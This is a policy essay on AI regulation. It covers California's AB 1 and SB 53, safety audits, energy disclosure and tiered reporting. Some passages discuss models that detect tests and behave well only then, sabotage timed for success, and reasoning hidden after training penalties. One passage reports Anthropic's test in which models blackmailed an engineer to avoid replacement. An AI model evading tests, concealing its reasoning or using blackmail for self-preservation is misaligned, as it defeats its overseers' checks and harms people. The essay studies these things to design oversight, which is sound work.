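On December 7, 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would go much further, AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". These evaluators would work inside the developers they assess. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure Europe uses for systemic risk, and add AI systems that improve themselves to the catastrophic risks the law covers.

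The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, and the state's Department of Justice is a formal sponsor. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, reports that some OpenAI employees support it too, although they don't speak for the company. He expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text, so the details may change before any vote.

Embedded evaluators would solve some of the problems METR faced. METR arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when it could no longer access the main model. A permanent evaluator there could have started at once and wouldn't have needed an invitation to return. They could also examine models that the company never releases, which outsiders can't test.

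Evaluators working inside a company risk adopting its point of view. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors stays at one nuclear plant. California could rotate evaluators between developers, but each would then know one company's secrets while working at a competitor.

### The objections to safety audits

There may not be enough auditors. A safety audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security and subjects such as biology, and AI companies pay people with these skills very well to work for them instead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many of these experts own shares in the companies they would audit. They propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

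The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. One of its advisers now works for OpenAI. None of this is improper, but strict limits on moving between AI companies and the organizations that check them would exclude a large share of the qualified people.

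Payment is a harder problem, because developers could favour lenient auditors just as they could favour lenient private regulators. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI has so few potential clients that it might never get below that limit. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but few organisations can work unpaid, and even METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The best solution is probably for the state to charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

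Security is a more serious concern in AI safety audits than in energy audits, because a safety auditor with full access could leak a model's weights rather than a company's electricity bills. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR did. Researchers are also developing systems that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small models not in commercial use.

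Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain, and some may be low, since METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days. But $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that triggers SB 53's main duties. It would be a much heavier burden for a start-up, so an audit rule should keep a revenue or spending test.

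### Models that recognise a test

The comparison between energy and safety is weakest on testing. An electricity meter gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present. Even if a company sent an inspector's prompts to its most efficient data centre, the meter there would still work correctly. But a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the safety test would then give the wrong result.

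Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then:

failure rate in tests = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)

Suppose a model never fails a test it recognises, but otherwise fails 4% of the time. If it recognised a quarter of its tests, it would show a failure rate of 3%. If its successor otherwise failed 6% of the time but recognised 90% of its tests, it would show only 0.6%. The new model would look five times safer even though it failed 50% more often when it didn't recognise a test.

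Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests that none of the models tested could reliably tell apart from real use, but a more capable model might notice differences that those models missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the tests, adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage its users' work only when it was confident of success. Such a model could pass even a perfectly realistic test if it doubted that sabotage would succeed.

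Tests can still expose serious problems. In August 2026, AISI reported that during one of its cybersecurity tests, an AI agent had behaved in ways the institute had not authorised. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

If a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one in the same test, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests. Readers can't tell which from the failure rate alone, so a safety report should state how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, and give the failure rate for those cases separately.

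That remedy works only while a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. If training penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would then overestimate how much it had improved.

A rule could require developers to disclose whether any training penalised or rewarded the content of a model's reasoning, even by accident. An auditor would need training records to check the disclosure, which is a strong argument for going beyond AAL-1.

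The closest physical parallel is Volkswagen's emissions software. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars that could detect an official test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and switched on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, they produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. The laboratory's instruments accurately measured exhaust that was cleaner than what the cars produced on the road.

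Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Safety auditors could similarly compare a model's test results with a random sample of its real use. If a model tried to get around restrictions in 0.1% of tests but in 1% of comparable real tasks, the auditor would know the tests were unreliable, even without knowing why.

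Finding the cause would be harder than at Volkswagen, where engineers had deliberately written software that investigators could eventually find. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an auditor might search every document and interview every employee and find nothing wrong. Sampling real use also works poorly for rare disasters, because the first clear sign might be the disaster itself.

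## Deciding who sees the data and keeping companies from going silent

An auditor can check a company's energy figure only if the company has produced one, and most AI developers publish nothing about their models' energy use. A rule has to specify who receives the data and make silence less attractive than disclosure.

### The decline in energy disclosure

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. It counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the model's weights or enough information about its computing for outsiders to estimate energy use or emissions.

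Before 2019, no developer in the sample disclosed anything directly. Direct disclosure rose to 10% of notable models in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, and then fell. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with neither direct nor indirect disclosure.

Luccioni and colleagues also checked which models people used in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, and models with direct disclosure handled 2%. The share without disclosure was probably higher elsewhere, since most people used ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and OpenAI had not yet published its 0.34 Wh figure.

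Part of the decline came from a change in who builds notable models, as companies with products to sell replaced research groups. But some companies also disclosed less than before. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. The average score in their transparency index fell from 58 to 40 that year, although they had also changed the questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

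Newer counts are no better. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face disclosed any environmental footprint, and that many of the published values were inconsistent or wrong. That percentage overstates the problem, because many repositories hold copies or converted versions of existing models, which needed no new training. For the leading closed models, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy one model uses compared with another. ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public without publishing emissions data, climate targets or sustainability reports.

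A few companies have become more open. Google and Mistral published per-prompt figures in 2025, and Microsoft's 2026 environmental report gives power and water figures for individual data centres, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

### The "five cars" estimate

When companies publish nothing, outsiders' estimates circulate instead. The most famous comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They wanted to know the carbon cost of an architecture search, an automated process that tries out many designs for a model. Google researchers had described such a search without reporting its energy use, so Strubell and her colleagues estimated how long it would have taken on a machine with eight common chips:

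1.515 kW × 274,120 hours × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh ≈ 626,000 lb of CO2e

The 1.58 is the average PUE of the world's data centres at the time, and the 0.954 is the average emissions rate of US electricity. The total was about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel. In the same table, training a single large model of the time was estimated to emit 192 lb, about 3,300 times less. But one author shared the table on Twitter, and news outlets reported that training one AI model could emit as much carbon as five cars.

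Two years later, Patterson and colleagues published Google's own figure for the search in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). It was 88 times lower than the outside estimate, which was based on every trial running at full size. The Google researchers had tested designs on a small task and scaled up only the best ones. That misunderstanding alone would have made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the rest of the gap.

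| What the figure describes | Tonnes of CO2e | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Training one large model, 2019 estimate | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Google's architecture search, 2019 outside estimate | 284 | 5 |
| The same search, Google's 2021 figure | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| Training GPT-3, 2021 estimate | 552 | 10 |
| Training Meta's Llama 3 models, Meta's figure | 11,390 | 200 |

Google's silence therefore hurt the company. Liang, So and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Level Out*, complained that the field's most widely cited estimate was off by a factor of 88. Google could have prevented the error by publishing one number in the original paper. Patterson and colleagues recommended that researchers measure and report their energy use so that others don't have to reconstruct it later. Anyone who still applies the "five cars" estimate to a leading model now underestimates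 its emissions, since Meta's figure is 40 times higher.

### The 3 Wh estimate

The claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search has even weaker origins. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". De Vries combined this with the figure of 0.3 Wh per search from a 2009 Google blog post to get about 3 Wh per request.

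Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old when de Vries used it. Hennessy was also talking about cost, which depends on the price of chips as well as electricity.

Luccioni and colleagues then read 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Fifty-three repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search, and only 5 called for caution or more transparency. Three months later, Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) repeated that ChatGPT used nearly ten times as much electricity as a search, but a few paragraphs later gave OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh, which is about the same as Google's old figure for a search.

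The 3 Wh estimate may have been reasonable for 2023, since Google's later claims imply that its median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. By 2025 the estimate was probably about ten times too high for an ordinary ChatGPT request, and again the error made OpenAI look worse. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all declined to share per-prompt figures, according to Brookings, so journalists had little data to correct the estimate with.

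Missing data can also make the industry look better. A popular claim is that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues found that this figure came from the Boston Consulting Group, which did not publish the calculation behind it. Google commissioned a later report that repeated the claim.

Newer estimates are more careful. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm, released CLEER, which estimates the energy use of closed models from more than 2,400 test runs on open ones. By its estimates, choosing a different model for the same task could change energy use more than 30-fold. Price isn't a reliable guide to energy use, because the cheaper model had the higher estimated use in about a fifth of comparisons.

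The firm plans to replace its estimates with companies' own measurements whenever they publish trustworthy ones. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap that he hoped developers who thought the estimates were wrong would "prove it with some actual data". Developers have a good reason to do this if their true figures are lower than the estimates, and to keep quiet if they are higher.

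### Why silence should collapse

In 1981, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published versions of an economic argument that disclosure by companies with nothing to hide should force the others to disclose too. Suppose five companies have hidden scores from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and readers assume that any silent company is average.

| Round | Scores of the silent companies | Score that readers assume | Who discloses |
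|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Nobody else needs to |

Each disclosure makes the companies that stay silent look worse, until readers can infer the last company's score. If this happened with AI, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

The argument works only if disclosure has little downside for a company. If the downside is as much as 1.1 points on this scale, only the companies with scores of 1 and 2 disclose, because the company with a score of 3 would gain just one point. Google already has the meters, so measuring costs it little, but publishing can do more harm. A prompt that uses 0.2 Wh on a 700-watt chip occupies the chip for about a second, which costs about $0.0006 at $2 per chip-hour. A competitor could compare that with the price of the service and estimate the company's profit margin. Gamazaychikov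 told Axios that competition made companies reluctant to share data.

Readers must also be able to verify the figure. If they can't, the worst company can claim a score of 1, so the best company gains nothing by telling the truth. Readers can't verify OpenAI's 0.34 Wh figure because nobody outside the company knows what it includes.

Readers also have to know that the company has the information. They know this for energy, since every large data centre has an electricity bill, but often not for safety. If a developer publishes no result for a test of bioweapons knowledge, readers can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never ran the test. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt is enough to let companies with bad news stay silent.

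Finally, readers have to notice when companies withhold information and punish them for it. Wan and colleagues' 2025 index placed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Amazon's position on environmental data is similar. Its sustainability chief told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint, yet the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao ranked Amazon last of four big technology companies for transparency, partly because it doesn't publish its electricity consumption.

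### Whether users respond to energy labels

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested whether people would act on energy information. They asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of two AI models and then use it. Everyone saw that one model had five stars for performance and the other had three. A randomly chosen group also saw energy labels like those on European refrigerators, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model.

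| | Without energy labels | With energy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 173 |
| Chose the efficient model | 4.7% | 39.3% |

This effect is very large, and it was stronger among people who cared more about the environment. Still, about 60% of people who saw the labels chose the less efficient model.

Both "models" were GPT-4o mini. People who chose the efficient option still rated their satisfaction lower (a median of 5.33 versus 6.00) and thought the answers were slightly worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, since the three stars had led people to expect less. That is plausible, but people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The choice had no clear effect on how much people used the model, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

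The participants made one choice, for a small payment, between two unfamiliar products. Someone who relies on a particular model at work would probably care more about performance and less about the label. The experiment is still good evidence that energy information can influence people who see it while choosing. A figure on page 80 of a sustainability report is unlikely to have the same effect, so a rule could require the label in the menu where users select a model.

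A public safety label might not work as well. Much of the danger from a model that can help with a cyberattack falls on people who never use it, so its users have less reason to switch. The same is true of carbon emissions, but a safety label carries an extra risk because a criminal might well look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a simple ranking would help them find it.

### Punishing selective disclosure

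In their 2011 paper "Greenwash", the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled what happens when activists punish companies that publish only good news. Some companies in the model respond by publishing everything, but others publish less. Silence is relatively safe because outsiders can't be sure the company knows its own results.

To see why, consider a simplified example in which a company has one good result and one bad one. The numbers below are the benefit to its reputation minus any expected penalty.

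| What the company publishes | No penalties | Penalty for selective disclosure | Penalties for selective disclosure and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Only the good result | **7** | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 5 | **5** | 2 |

If the only penalty is for selective disclosure, the company publishes nothing instead of publishing only one result. It publishes both results only when silence is penalized too. Lyon and Maxwell also saw a case for policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which track a company's effects on the environment and make it harder to plead ignorance. The equivalent for safety is to require companies to run the test as well as publish its result.

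Honest companies can also look worse than silent ones. Of the big technology companies in de Vries-Gao's analysis, only Meta discloses the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. He calculated from Meta's 2025 figures that this indirect use was about 24 times the water used at its data centres. A careless reader might conclude that Meta uses far more water than its competitors, when they may have left most of theirs out.

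### Silence about safety tests

Something similar happened to Anthropic in May 2025, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic's model had resorted to blackmail.

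The next month, Anthropic published results from a similar scenario for 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its competitors' models were no better, but the results suggest that Claude was not unusual. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

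Other developers published their cards late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. The February 2026 dispute over Google's Deep Think was also about missing evaluations.

These companies also faced criticism. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage, so it is hard to prove that Anthropic fared worse. But a model that blackmails an engineer makes a better headline than a missing document, which mostly interests specialists. A developer's communications staff could reasonably conclude that publishing the test was a mistake.

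California's SB 53 now penalises developers that publish nothing when they release a new frontier model, but they can still say very little about each test. The law's ban on misleading statements might encourage shorter reports, because a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer to defend. Requiring every developer to report results for the same list of dangers would help, because the developer with the most alarming result would no longer be the only one reporting.

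Regulators could also promise not to penalise a developer merely for reporting a bad test result. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. That protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and an AI rule would need similar limits so that a developer couldn't avoid a penalty for a reckless release by reporting it.

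### Public, confidential and tiered reports

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on confidential reporting for energy use. Ebert and colleagues object to this because it leaves out researchers, campaign groups and the public.

Confidentiality has advantages. A company may give a regulator an exact prompt count that it would never publish, and a regulator that can impose fines doesn't need to rely on customers to react. But with confidentiality, fewer people look for mistakes, such as the inconsistencies in Google's carbon and water figures. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator has done anything with the data.

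California's SB 53 combines public and confidential disclosure. Developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state keeps incident reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary of them each year from 2027.

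Requiring developers to explain redactions is a good idea because it shows readers where information is missing. But the developer decides what to redact, and the statute doesn't require it to send the full text to the state automatically. A stronger rule would have the regulator receive the unredacted version and check whether each redaction was justified.

A tiered rule could divide the information like this:

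| Information | Public | Regulator | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per prompt and what it includes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of prompts | Rounded, or a year late | Exact | Exact, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Capability results and test conditions | Yes, unless they would help an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Test questions and model answers | Harmless examples | Yes | Where their work requires it |
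| Methods that defeat a safeguard | Only that they exist | Yes | Only to help test or fix it |

Tiered access requires somebody to approve the researchers, protect the data and settle disputes over what counts as a secret. A useful test for commercial secrecy is whether a competitor already publishes the same information. Microsoft publishes figures for individual data centres, which makes it harder for Amazon or Google to argue that theirs must stay secret.

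Tiers should also cover business customers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that Amazon's cloud service gives customers emissions by service and region, but doesn't break them down by token for AI models. Customers need that breakdown to choose a more efficient model. A company that doesn't want to publish it could provide it under contract.

### When details would help an attacker

Safety results can require more secrecy than energy figures, because a detailed report on a biological test could help someone build a weapon. Publishing Google's 0.24 Wh figure may help a competitor, but it carries no such risk. If a developer wrote that its model reliably solved one step in making a pathogen and failed at another, an attacker would learn which step to use the model for and which would require other help.

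A developer therefore sometimes has a good reason for silence, which weakens the pressure to disclose. Readers can reasonably suspect bad news when an energy report has a gap, but when a report on biological weapons has one, they can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or itself. The regulator's confirmation matters more here than it does for energy because it is the only way the public can find out which.

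However, much of a safety report would seldom help an attacker, including the number of attempts, the model version and the developer's conclusion about whether the model crossed a danger level. Developers should have to publish these details even when they withhold the test questions and answers.

Researchers who discover a security flaw in software usually tell the company privately and publish the details later, often after 90 days, so that the company has time to fix it. This works less well for AI models, because a developer may not know how to remove a weakness, and a fix that blocks one disguised request may not block the next. A developer that has released a model's weights also can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule for AI should therefore let the regulator extend the delay, but require it to review each extension so that the details don't stay secret indefinitely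 by default.
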